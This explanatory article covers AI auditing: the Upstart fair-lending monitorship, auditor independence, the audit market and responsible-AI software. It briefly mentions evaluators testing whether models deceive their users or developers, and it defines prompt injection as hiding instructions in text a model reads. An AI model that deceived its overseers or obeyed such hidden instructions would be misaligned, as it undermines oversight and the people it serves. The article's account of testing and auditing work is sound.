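# AI auditing firms, responsible-AI software and whether audits hold developers to account

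## What an AI audit is and what accountability requires

In an AI audit, an auditor examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The name and much of the method come from financial auditing, in which an outside accountant checks a company's books so that investors don't have to rely on the company's word. AI auditors have examined hiring tools, credit models, face-analysis software and social media platforms, and more recently frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Some auditors are accountants or specialist firms that sell audits, while others are academics, journalists, regulators or non-profit institutes. A growing number of laws require audits, including the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms.

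Supporters hope that audits will make developers accountable, meaning that developers have to explain their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Whether an audit does this depends on who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, what becomes public and who can act on a bad result. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against predetermined criteria. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) counts an independent assessment as an audit only if it aims, openly or implicitly, at accountability. Under the first, looser definition, a company that commissions a report and does nothing with it has still had an audit.

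### A loan model, step by step

Suppose an online lender uses a machine-learning model to predict which applicants will repay, and a civil-rights group suspects that the model turns away too many Black applicants. The lender agrees to an audit. Upstart, an American lending platform, is a close real counterpart. In December 2020, Upstart and two of its critics, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to monitor the platform's model. The last of the firm's four public reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), openly describes the limits of such work.

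An audit begins with the engagement, a contract that settles who appoints the auditor, who pays and who controls the report. The auditor cannot yet establish anything about the model, but the contract already limits how much readers will be able to believe. It determines much of the auditor's independence, meaning freedom from financial, organisational or political ties that could sway the conclusion. If the lender may withhold the report, published reports will tend to be the flattering ones.

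Next, the parties agree on the scope: the systems, risks and period the audit will cover. Our auditor will examine one version of the model, two years of applications, and differences by race and sex. She will not learn about differences by age, or about advertising that never reached some neighbourhoods. Upstart's monitor did not assess disparities for American Indian, Alaska Native or multiracial applicants because its estimates for those groups were too unreliable. It also assumed, without testing, that the model served a legitimate business need.

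Criteria are the standard, law or claim against which the auditor judges the system. For Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, they have to be conditions that an auditor can observe or verify, clear enough to support an unambiguous opinion. A common one in lending is the adverse impact ratio. Say the lender approves 60% of white applicants and 51% of Black applicants:

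$$\text{adverse impact ratio} = \frac{\text{approval rate, Black applicants}}{\text{approval rate, white applicants}} = \frac{0.51}{0.60} = 0.85$$

A rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning, and the lender passes under that rule. Upstart's monitor used 0.90, and under that threshold the same model and data show a disparity that needs further work. An auditor can't determine by measurement which threshold is right. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, advises evaluators to set the threshold before they test, because otherwise they can too easily explain away a bad result (Bogen 2025, *Assessing AI*).

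Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, she can submit applications she has made up and see the scores. White-box access lets her inspect the model's internals, and fuller arrangements add documents, staff and logs. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, partly because the auditor can be sure that what she observes is the system's own behaviour. They concede that it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Bogen points out that a model can pass a statistical test for bias while still relying on unacceptable stereotypes that don't show in its outputs. The past loan records also come from the lender, and the auditor may have no independent way to confirm that they are complete.

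In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests herself. In what Lam and colleagues call indirect verification, the lender runs them and the auditor checks the evidence, for example by interviewing staff or watching someone repeat a calculation. The lender may produce much of that evidence with responsible-AI software, a class of products for documenting, testing or monitoring AI systems against ethical or legal requirements. Lam and colleagues, who work with the audit firm BABL AI, prefer indirect verification because it separates the person who tests from the person who judges the test, but they admit that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

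Either way, sample size matters. If the auditor has only 200 applicants from each group, the gap of nine percentage points is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual cut-off of 1.96, so chance could explain it. With 2,000 from each group, the same gap is 5.7 standard errors, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test and liken its starting assumption to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes the model is fair, the burden of proof falls on whoever says otherwise, and a small dataset favours the lender.

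The auditor now gives an opinion. Assurance is how much confidence her conclusion warrants, and accountants distinguish two levels. For limited assurance, she does less work and reports only that nothing came to her attention to suggest a breach. For reasonable assurance, she gathers enough evidence to state that the lender meets the criteria. Neither level is a guarantee, but the public often thinks an audit provides one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the expectations gap and propose a separate scale of assurance levels for frontier developers.

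Lam and colleagues want every published audit report to show the result on each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion, with the client free to correct factual errors before publication. They note that most auditors publish neither outcomes nor procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Upstart's monitor, for example, had identified a probably viable alternative model with smaller disparities for Black applicants, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was complete. The monitor therefore recommended a method for future updates instead of that alternative model.

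The auditor does not control the remedy. Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but declined the most important one, which concerned when a less discriminatory model is accurate enough to replace the existing one. Any estimate of a model's accuracy is uncertain, so Relman Colfax, the monitor, proposed accepting an alternative whose accuracy fell within the existing model's range of uncertainty. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly, and argued that the monitor's approach would sacrifice too much accuracy. The monitor conceded that a court might take a stricter view than its own, but warned that if an alternative has to match the existing model's accuracy exactly, lenders may rarely if ever adopt one.

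### Neighbouring terms

An evaluation is a test of what a model does or can do. Feeding ten thousand invented applications to the loan model is an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit when someone compares the result with a criterion and reports a conclusion. In a red-team exercise, people try to make the system misbehave, for instance by seeking approval for a loan application that lists a fictitious employer. Bogen observes that the term covers both open-ended searches for unforeseen harms and targeted tests of a single safeguard, which need different people and different rules.

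An impact assessment examines whom a system might affect and how. It is usually done in-house before launch and produces a list of risks, whereas an audit, as Lam and colleagues define it, must end in a determination such as pass or fail. A certificate is an outside body's statement that an organisation or product meets a published standard. It may rest on a careful audit, but the certificate alone does not show the audit's scope. Accreditation is an official body's recognition that a certifying or auditing organisation is competent and impartial. In Britain, that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

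### Whose auditor?

The most useful labels for audits depend on the auditor's contract with the company. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, call an audit first-party if the company examines itself, second-party if it hires the auditor, and third-party if the auditor has no contract with it. Other writers define these terms differently, and they differ most on how to classify hired auditors.

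| Source | Company's own staff | Contractor the company hires | Outsider with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves and colleagues | first-party | second-party | third-party |
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| Brundage and colleagues | self-assessment | third-party | third-party |

Birhane and colleagues class even the "independent auditors" of the Digital Services Act as internal, because the platforms engage them. Companies and lawmakers, by contrast, often describe a paid contractor as a third party. The distinction matters because the two kinds of auditor face different pressures. When the researcher Deb Raji called for legal protection for third-party auditors in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), she meant journalists, academics and civil-society groups, some of whom companies had tried to stop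 with lawsuits or anti-hacking laws. Paid contractors don't face that threat, but they have an incentive to keep their client.

Some arrangements fall between an ordinary commission and an outsider's investigation. Upstart's monitor, for example, had an agreement with both the company and its critics.

### Breadth, independence and access

Bogen sorts audits and similar exercises along two dimensions. One is breadth, which runs from exploratory through structured and focused to specific. For the loan model, an exploratory inquiry might ask borrowers and staff what goes wrong. A structured one would work through a list of known harms, a focused one would study racial discrimination by several methods, and a specific one would compute the adverse impact ratio and compare it with 0.90. Broad inquiries can find problems nobody had thought of, while specific ones produce a number that a regulator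 can act on but miss any problem the number doesn't measure.

The other dimension is independence, and auditors often give up access to gain credibility. The lender's own analysts can see the code, the data and the launch plans, but they may choose the tests most likely to come out well, and their managers can ignore them. A journalist can publish anything she finds, but may be able to test only the public version of the product, after the harm has begun. The hired contractor falls in between, with some inside access and an interest in being hired again. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) placed New York City's hiring law at the specific end of the first dimension, with medium to high independence, good for comparing employers but poor at finding new kinds of discrimination.

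This trade-off is common, though a court or regulator can reduce it. The US Department of Justice's 2022 settlement of a housing-discrimination case with Meta required the company to hire an outside reviewer, and the government could reject Meta's candidate. The reviewer did not depend on Meta's goodwill for access, because the agreement listed the information Meta had to hand over and either side could take disputes to a judge.

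### Behaviour, procedures and claims

An auditor may be checking the system's measured behaviour, the organisation's procedures, or the truth of what the company tells the public. A company can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose the lender retrains its model and the ratio rises to 0.95, but the auditor finds that nobody repeats the test after each update. The model passes, but the lender's procedures do not, and the next update may undo the improvement.

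A lender with a risk committee and immaculate records that documents an impact ratio of 0.75 every month will still meet any criterion that requires only record-keeping. The criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for New York's hiring law include a named person accountable for bias, a completed risk assessment and disclosure of the impact ratios, but the disclosure criterion sets no minimum ratio.

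A public claim such as "our model does not use race" can be true even when the model's outcomes differ by race. Relman Colfax found no protected characteristics among Upstart's variables and no quantitative evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, although its method could not rule out proxies that form when variables combine inside the model. It still found that the model produced significant approval disparities for Black applicants. Critics call it audit washing, or audit theatre, when a company uses a weak or narrow audit to suggest that a system is safe or fair.

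### From a finding to a consequence

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Openness alone is not enough, because a company can publish everything and still answer to nobody in particular. Consequences can include a ruined reputation as well as fines, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. Many public audit offices, for example, can expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it, so they rely on a parliament to apply pressure.

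Accountability through an AI audit requires a finding, a forum that hears it, a power to act on it, and a change that someone can check. The audit supplies only the finding. A confidentiality clause can keep the finding from the forum, and a forum without powers can do little but complain. The audited company can also announce a new model that nobody tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) calls audits necessary but insufficient for accountability, because developers do not always act on the results. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers, as well as audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some audits led to the outcomes their auditors wanted.

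Upstart's case went further along the chain than most. There was a public finding, and two advocacy groups took part. But Relman Colfax, the monitor, could only evaluate, recommend and report. It could not impose its answer on the disputed point, and no court settled the question during the monitorship. As the monitorship was ending, Upstart also told the monitor that it had developed a new technique for finding less discriminatory models, but the monitor did not validate the details.

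## The firms that sell AI audits and the size of their market

Few companies negotiate an audit with their critics, as Upstart did. Most pay a firm to do the audit, which makes it a second-party audit even when the firm advertises it as a third-party one. Some of these firms were founded to audit AI, while others came from older trades and still work and charge much as they did before.

### Who sells audits

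The mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded one of the first specialist firms, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), in 2016. BABL AI followed in 2018 and Holistic AI in 2020, and Eticas does similar work from Barcelona. These firms examine a particular system, very often a hiring tool, and the company that built or uses it pays them. Holistic AI also sells software. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, quotes O'Neil as saying that she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me".

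Long before AI audits, American employers paid psychologists and statisticians to check whether hiring tests screened out too many women or minority candidates. DCI Consulting and APTMetrics come from that business. A bias audit of a hiring algorithm is similar to their earlier work and uses the same selection rates and impact ratios. They sell it to the same personnel departments for a consulting fee. *Global AI Bias Audit Services Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2026-2032* (2026), by the market-research company LP Information, profiles both firms alongside BABL AI and ORCAA.

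The "Big Four" accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, sell mainly to large organisations. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists them with the specialists as typical second-party auditors. The AI Now Institute records that Deloitte's AI Institute teamed up with Chatterbox Labs, a maker of model-testing software, as early as March 2021. Risk consultancies have since moved staff to AI work for which there was hardly any demand three years ago, according to Forrester's *Announcing The Inaugural Risk Consulting Services Landscape, Q3 2026* (2026). They usually charge a fixed fee for standard jobs such as a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a company's controls over data and security. Forrester expects clients to move towards payment by results for larger projects that reorganise a risk department, but an auditor paid that way could hardly stay impartial.

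Security and certification assessors, such as Schellman and its competitor A-LIGN, sell reports and certificates to technology companies, which show them to their own customers. BSI, the British standards body, tests algorithms and datasets against technical standards, and the company being examined pays for this too. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), the firm's chief executive, welcomes a new joint product from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, an insurance start-up, which combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents. Assessors repeat the tests every quarter, which gives them regular fees from work that used to be occasional.

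Non-profit evaluators have a much narrower clientele. METR, in California, measures what the most advanced models can do and reviews developers' safety claims. Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit in London, is best known for testing whether models deceive their users or developers. Both grew with the help of philanthropic grants. METR says it takes no money from frontier labs, Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Much of this work is evaluation rather than strict auditing. Commercial firms also compete for it, including the defence contractor Booz Allen. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that too many evaluations measure only performance, and that many do not check how often a model writes vulnerable software or how much its answers vary with the prompt.

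Firms that audit AI commercially often also sell fixes for the faults they find. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, interviewed suppliers for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). Many offered to fix the weaknesses they found, and the larger ones generally took an active part in the work. Desai warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny when it assesses controls it helped to design. Accountants have strict rules on this for financial audits, but no general rule prevents AI auditors from assessing their own work.

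### The field in 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues set out to map the AI auditing field when nobody had a reliable picture of who was in it. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to contacts at every organisation. They received 152 replies, but only 56 came from people who had worked on an audit. Of those 56, sixteen had been hired contractors, twelve had audited their own employer and eleven had worked without a contract. Ninety of the 152 respondents were in the United States, and the researchers heard from only one auditor each in Africa, Asia and South America. The percentages therefore describe a small, mostly American group, surveyed before New York City's law on hiring tools took effect.

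Nearly all of these auditors had invented their own method, and only 7% used a standard framework and set of tools. More than three-quarters checked a model's accuracy and fairness, but only about half checked whether people harmed by it could report the harm or appeal.

The auditors published very little. The researchers asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied documentation of any kind, and four linked to results. Several cited confidentiality agreements, though 82% agreed in principle that auditors should make at least some of this material public. The people whom respondents named most often as the best auditors had all published at least one audit.

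The auditors ranked clients' reluctance as their biggest obstacle, followed by cost. Liz O'Sullivan, then chief executive of the audit firm Parity, described corporate lawyers who thought a company was safer if it did not know how much its models discriminated. Clients who agreed to an audit often did not act on the findings. Of the auditors who answered, 65% said clients would not commit to fixing problems by a set date, and 80% had recommended changes that the client never made.

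Ninety-five percent of respondents wanted the law to require audits. They ranked formal accreditation of auditors near the bottom of their legislative priorities, even though O'Sullivan feared that a vague legal requirement would attract "a whole rush of disingenuous businesses".

### Counting firms in Britain

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the United Kingdom, employing 12,572 people and producing £1.01 billion of gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy in. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, mistakenly reported the figure as revenue, which would normally be higher.

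DSIT's count of 524 firms includes consultants, trainers and makers of technical tools as well as auditors. The largest group is 225 companies that develop AI. Another 182 are diversified businesses, and 33 use AI and do their assurance work in-house. Only 84 firms specialise in assurance. These specialists account for £360 million of the value added, an average of about £4.3 million each, and most are small. DSIT excluded universities and non-profits.

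The staff figures may be unreliable. The specialists and the AI developers have 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people for the other 215 firms, or two or three each. That seems very low for a group that presumably includes the big accounting firms.

An earlier government study, from 2023, found only 17 specialists. DSIT treats the rise to 84 as evidence of rapid growth. Some of the rise surely does reflect growth, but the two numbers come from separate studies, and part of the increase may be due to a more thorough search in the later one.

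No one has properly recounted the firms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) repeats the figure of 524 and adds that 161 of them are based in Britain. In 2024 DSIT expected the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years. The roadmap raises this forecast to £18.8 billion if the country removes the barriers to wider use of AI. Starting from £1.01 billion, the implied growth rate goes from about 18% a year to about 30%. The extra £12 billion comes from an assumption about how widely companies will adopt AI, and no survey of auditors supports it. DSIT had still not revised its count by June 2026, and in September the trade association techUK was using the 2024 figure to advertise *One year on*, an event about progress since the roadmap.

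### Two market reports that disagree

Among commercial forecasters, LP Information values the worldwide market for AI bias audit services at $636 million in 2025, whereas Global Insight Services' *AI Model Auditing Market Analysis and Forecast to 2035* puts the worldwide market for AI model auditing at $0.2 billion in the same year.

| Source | What it counts | Size | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
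| LP Information | Bias audit services, worldwide | $636 million in 2025 | 5.5% a year, to $933 million in 2032 |
| Global Insight Services | Model auditing, worldwide, including software, consulting and internal audit | $0.2 billion in 2025 | 29.6% a year, to $2.1 billion in 2035 |
| DSIT | All AI assurance in the UK, including advice, training and tools | £1.01 billion of value added in 2024 | About 18% a year implied by its 2024 forecast |

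The total for bias audits is about three times the total for model audits, although it should be smaller because a bias audit is one kind of model audit. If both forecasts came true, the bias audit total would remain larger until the early 2030s.

No adjustment can reconcile the two forecasts, because they cover different companies. LP Information profiles small specialists and employment consultancies, and lists Holistic AI twice. Global Insight Services profiles IBM, Microsoft, the Big Four and other large companies such as Nvidia and Siemens. No company appears on both lists. Both forecasters also divide the market in ways that have little to do with auditing. LP Information, for instance, sorts bias audits into "cloud based" and "on premise", a distinction that makes sense for software but not for an auditor's opinion.

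Each total looks doubtful on its own. If the fifteen firms that LP Information names earned the whole $636 million, they would average $42 million each. That is between seven and eight times what DSIT's figures suggest for a British specialist, though this compares sales with value added. LP Information may be crediting much of the total to technology and consulting companies that it does not profile. Global Insight Services projects that firms will audit more than 120,000 models a year, but does not say when. At 2025's sales, that would come to less than $1,700 per model for software and labour together. Global Insight Services also names Europe as the leading region in one paragraph and North America in another. Its growth rate fits its forecast only if the starting figure of $0.2 billion was rounded up from about $0.16 billion.

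DSIT's estimate for Britain alone, about $1.3 billion, is larger than both worldwide totals combined. That is possible only because "assurance" covers much more than auditing. All three figures depend mainly on what each one includes, and none can show how many AI audits took place.

There is better evidence on narrower questions, such as how many firms and staff the industry has. These counts are rough but can be checked against company records. They suggest that most of the firms are small specialists and that the industry is growing quickly from a low base. Public funding is modest so far. The roadmap announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, and an earlier competition split just over £500,000 among four teams working on bias audits. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) lists venture capital among the main forces shaping the field, along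 with traditional auditors and the makers of standards. Published audits would measure the work done most directly, but four links from 43 auditors are too few for that.

### Why companies buy

Most suppliers told the DRCF that clients came to them mainly to protect their reputations. They also said that clients were increasingly motivated by legal duties, particularly under the European Union's AI Act and New York's hiring law, and they were preparing services for these foreign rules before British ones. In an earlier survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only when the public pushes them.

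A company may also need an audit to make a sale. Desai writes that executives choosing an AI vendor want to know who assessed it, which safeguards the assessor examined and what the assessor left out. Government buyers can ask the same questions, and Groves and colleagues urge policymakers to use purchasing rules to spread assurance. Public bodies in defence hire outsiders partly because they lack the skills to check suppliers' claims themselves, and sometimes because outsiders may be cheaper, according to techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*.

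Insurance is a newer and less certain source of demand for audits. An insurer that covers losses caused by an AI agent has reason to want the agent tested thoroughly, since it will pay if the agent fails. AIUC's business is built on that idea, but there is little evidence yet that insurers in general require audits.

AI auditors gained a new group of customers in late 2026. After a White House accord in September called for independent assessments, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Before the accord, Curi had already described a race among non-profits, start-ups and established contractors to become the accepted evaluators.

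A company that buys an audit to protect its reputation or answer a customer's questionnaire may be content with the cheapest report that satisfies its readers. Some suppliers admitted to the DRCF that assurance can turn into box-ticking where no regulator enforces a standard.

### What limits supply

Anyone may call themselves an AI auditor. Several organisations certify individual practitioners, but the British roadmap found the quality of these certificates hard to judge, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service had accredited none of the organisations that issued them. Desai, whose firm would gain from stricter rules, points out that the White House accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary on the accord, warns that careful firms risk losing business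 to careless ones that charge less.

Few people have all the skills an AI audit requires. Groves and colleagues interviewed fifteen practitioners and experts, who agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each. The DRCF's interviews suggested that small firms were short of staff and that large ones could lack experts in niches such as facial recognition. The Alan Turing Institute, which studied auditors' skills for DSIT's roadmap, found that firms mostly train their own people because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. In June 2026, techUK reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that there was still no agreed list of competencies, clear career path or professional body.

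AI audits are not standardized, so clients can't easily compare quotations. One supplier may sell a few days of advice as assurance, while another may follow a system from design to daily use. A low price may simply mean a narrow scope. Getting access to the systems being audited adds to the cost. Clients' software vendors often refuse to open their systems, so some auditors place staff inside the client's team, and others have the client write access rights into its purchasing contracts.

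The British government considered three remedies: certifying individual auditors, certifying their procedures, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals, because technical standards for the other two were still immature and certifying procedures can be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, certification under one such scheme typically takes six months to a year, and many companies have not joined because of the price. A consortium is to spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of skills and a map of the information auditors need from clients. A professional register would come later, and auditing may be the first specialism to get one.

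## Software sold for responsible AI

Auditors increasingly work from records that their clients produce with software. A client may register its AI systems in one program, test them with another and give the auditor the output. Some vendors sell programs that produce the figures for a legally required audit.

### What the products do

The simplest products keep an inventory. Credo AI, an American vendor, sells a registry where a company lists its models, what it uses them for and its suppliers. Staff send each new use through an approval workflow, and the software logs their decisions. A registry entry is evidence that somebody approved a system, but not that the system works. IBM, SAP and OneTrust sell competing platforms. Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) compares thirteen platforms on functions such as finding AI systems, scoring their risk and collecting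 evidence.

Testing products run the system itself. Free code libraries such as Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 measure differences between groups. Other products test robustness, or how well a system copes with unusual or hostile input. Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attacks on models and agents (AI systems that act through other software) and ranks the weaknesses by severity, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026). In one such attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read.

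Monitoring products track an AI system while it is in use. Fiddler's software traces how an agent reached a decision, flags drifting behaviour and made-up answers, and keeps records for later audits. Other products automate legally required paperwork. The data-management company Collibra bought one such vendor, trail ML, to automate compliance with the European Union's AI Act (Stan, 2026, *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance*).

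The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* (2026) from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, groups such products and services into four categories. The report covers only comprehensive providers, so the more specialised products in this table illustrate its definitions and do not come from its list.

| IAPP category | What the customer buys | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and compliance | Registers, approval steps and documentation | Credo AI's governance platform |
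| Technical assessments and evaluations | Tests of data, performance, safety and fairness | Dreadnode's attack tests |
| Assurance and auditing | Independent checks against a policy, standard or law | Eticas's ITACA_144 |
| Consulting and advisory | Help with planning and running a governance programme | Credo AI's advisory service |

Credo AI appears twice, and the IAPP notes that many vendors work in several categories.

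### ITACA_144, a bias report from software

New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. Eticas, the Barcelona audit firm, sells a program for this purpose, ITACA_144. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), the firm's founder and its lead data scientist, call it a "lite" version of the firm's main platform in their short paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, and say it costs a fraction of what a manual audit does.

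They give no technical specification of the inputs, but the calculation needs a record of each candidate's sex, race or ethnicity, and result, which the client supplies. The program uses these records to compute each group's impact ratio, with the most successful group as the benchmark.

Someone still has to decide which records to use, because the law doesn't specify where the data should come from or what period they should cover. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspected from the population figures in some published audits that the data came from outside New York. They would require data from the past twelve months and from hiring relevant to the city.

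The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Software can apply that cut-off but can't determine whether leaving a group out is justified. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up about 0.04% of New Yorkers, so they will nearly always be left out. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also list people of two or more races among the groups that the law excludes. But their own census figures put that group at just over 3% of the city, so it would usually fall below the cut-off only when the auditor counts men and women separately.

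Equal impact ratios don't prove that a tool treats individuals fairly. A model that never receives a candidate's race may still use the languages she speaks as a substitute. To check for this, an auditor needs counterfactual tests, which change one attribute and leave the rest alone. The ratio also reflects only who the model ranked highly, not who got through the interviews or received an offer.

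Even a very low ratio may have no effect, because the law doesn't require anyone to act on it. The client could also supply false or incomplete records. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want regulators to examine a small random sample of audited systems in full, running each system together with its developers and auditors. Eticas has a commercial reason to stress the limits of its cheaper product, since it sells a fuller one that covers the steps before and after the model. But most of these limits apply to any program that computes impact ratios from a client's file.

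### Many tools for testing, few for accountability

The largest survey of audit tools, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), found many that help with standards and measurement. It covers 390 tools collected between August 2022 and September 2023, including checklists, guides and databases as well as software. The researchers also held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies. Most of the interviews were in North America and the rest in Europe.

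Of the 390 tools, 184 helped auditors to choose or manage standards, and 116 analysed a system's performance. Forty-three helped to discover harms and 42 to collect data. Only 13 supported advocacy, such as organising the people a system had harmed, 12 gave outsiders controlled access to models or data, and two helped auditors to communicate results. These counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several purposes. Of the standards tools, 75 were statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8% included code or data.

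The researchers used English-language and mostly public sources, so their collection probably contains too many free tools and too few commercial ones. But they searched further in the categories where they had found the fewest tools, and stopped only when they were no longer finding new kinds. The shortage of tools for advocacy and communication is therefore unlikely to result from a careless search.

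In interviews with Ojewale and colleagues, access to data was among the problems auditors mentioned most often. For-profit companies had built three-quarters of the tools for controlled access, and companies often made auditors disclose their purpose before granting access. One auditor from a civil-society group said that those who get access are "usually the people who are willing to say nice things". Auditors without access wrote their own scrapers, programs that copy information from websites, and had to keep repairing them. One journalist still preferred to work from outside, because an invited auditor may see very little.

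Many of the tools thus help auditors reach a finding, but few help them bring it to people who can act on it. Later work has not clearly changed this. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of tools by role and stage, starts from the problem that even people with clear responsibilities for AI lack effective tools to carry them out. The IAPP's four categories in 2026 all describe services for the organisation that builds or uses the AI, not for people trying to expose a harm or press for a remedy. However, the IAPP's guide is written for corporate buyers and would naturally miss free tools made by campaigners, so it can't show that these are still scarce.

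### Faulty measures in official tools

A tool can also give false comfort by measuring the wrong thing. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report from the non-profit World Privacy Forum, reviewed AI governance tools, mainly from governments and international bodies. More than 38% mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers had found problematic when used this way. At least twelve items in a catalogue from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did the same.

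One of the three is the 0.80 threshold from American employment law, known as the four-fifths rule. IAPP's *The well intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reports a concern that the rule is spreading worldwide as an easy automated test of discrimination, despite legal and technical criticism. A government elsewhere that adopts the rule for another purpose has no particular reason to think 0.80 is the right threshold.

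The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, are methods for explaining a model's outputs. SHAP divides a rejected loan applicant's score among the inputs, such as income and existing debts. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases similar to that applicant's. Both typically explain one decision at a time, so they can mislead someone who takes the result to show how the model treats everybody. Six of 18 tools from national governments mentioned one or both.

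The 38% figure probably overstates the share of tools that give bad advice, since a document that merely mentions SHAP counts the same as one that builds a test around it. Still, company directors can make the same mistake with commercial products. An article in Knowledge at Wharton warns that when a board approves a system because of favourable explanation charts, it is not approving the decisions the system will make about real customers.

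### Selling both the tool and the audit

Eticas sells bias-testing software and describes itself as an independent auditor. Holistic AI also sells both software and audits. A firm that sells both may review its own work. If its software assigns candidates to the wrong group, auditors who use the same software to check the results will repeat the error.

A vendor that sells software to the clients it audits may have a financial reason to soften its conclusions. The software usually brings in a yearly subscription, which may be worth more to the vendor than the audit fee, and a client that fails its audit may cancel both. This argument rests on incentives rather than documented cases, but clients and regulators would have difficulty detecting such a case if the report and the underlying records stayed confidential.

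Vendors can fairly answer that automation makes audits cheap enough for companies that would not pay for a manual one. The conflict matters less for a simple calculation such as an impact ratio, which anyone with the records can repeat, than for deciding whether the records are complete or a safeguard is good enough. A client can reduce the problem by hiring a second firm to check the raw data with its own code.

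### Who bought the testing vendors

Since 2024, security companies have bought many of the start-ups that test AI systems. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* explains that older security products could not handle threats such as prompt injection, and that their makers bought the missing technology instead of developing it. Security Careers Help's blog post *The great AI security gold rush* gives dates for the 2025 deals. A few buyers came from outside security. Anaconda, which runs an AI development platform, bought Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

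| Vendor | Buyer | Date | Price, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | 2024 | About $500 million (estimate) |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650 million |
| Invariant Labs | Snyk | June 2025 | – |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | About $300 million |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 2025 | – |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | – |
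| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | – |
| Haize Labs | Beacon Software | September 2026 | – |
| Fiddler | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | $400 million (press report) |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | $95 million (press report) |

The dates are announcement dates, and CrowdStrike had not completed its two purchases by early November. Several of these vendors sell protective software as well as tests.

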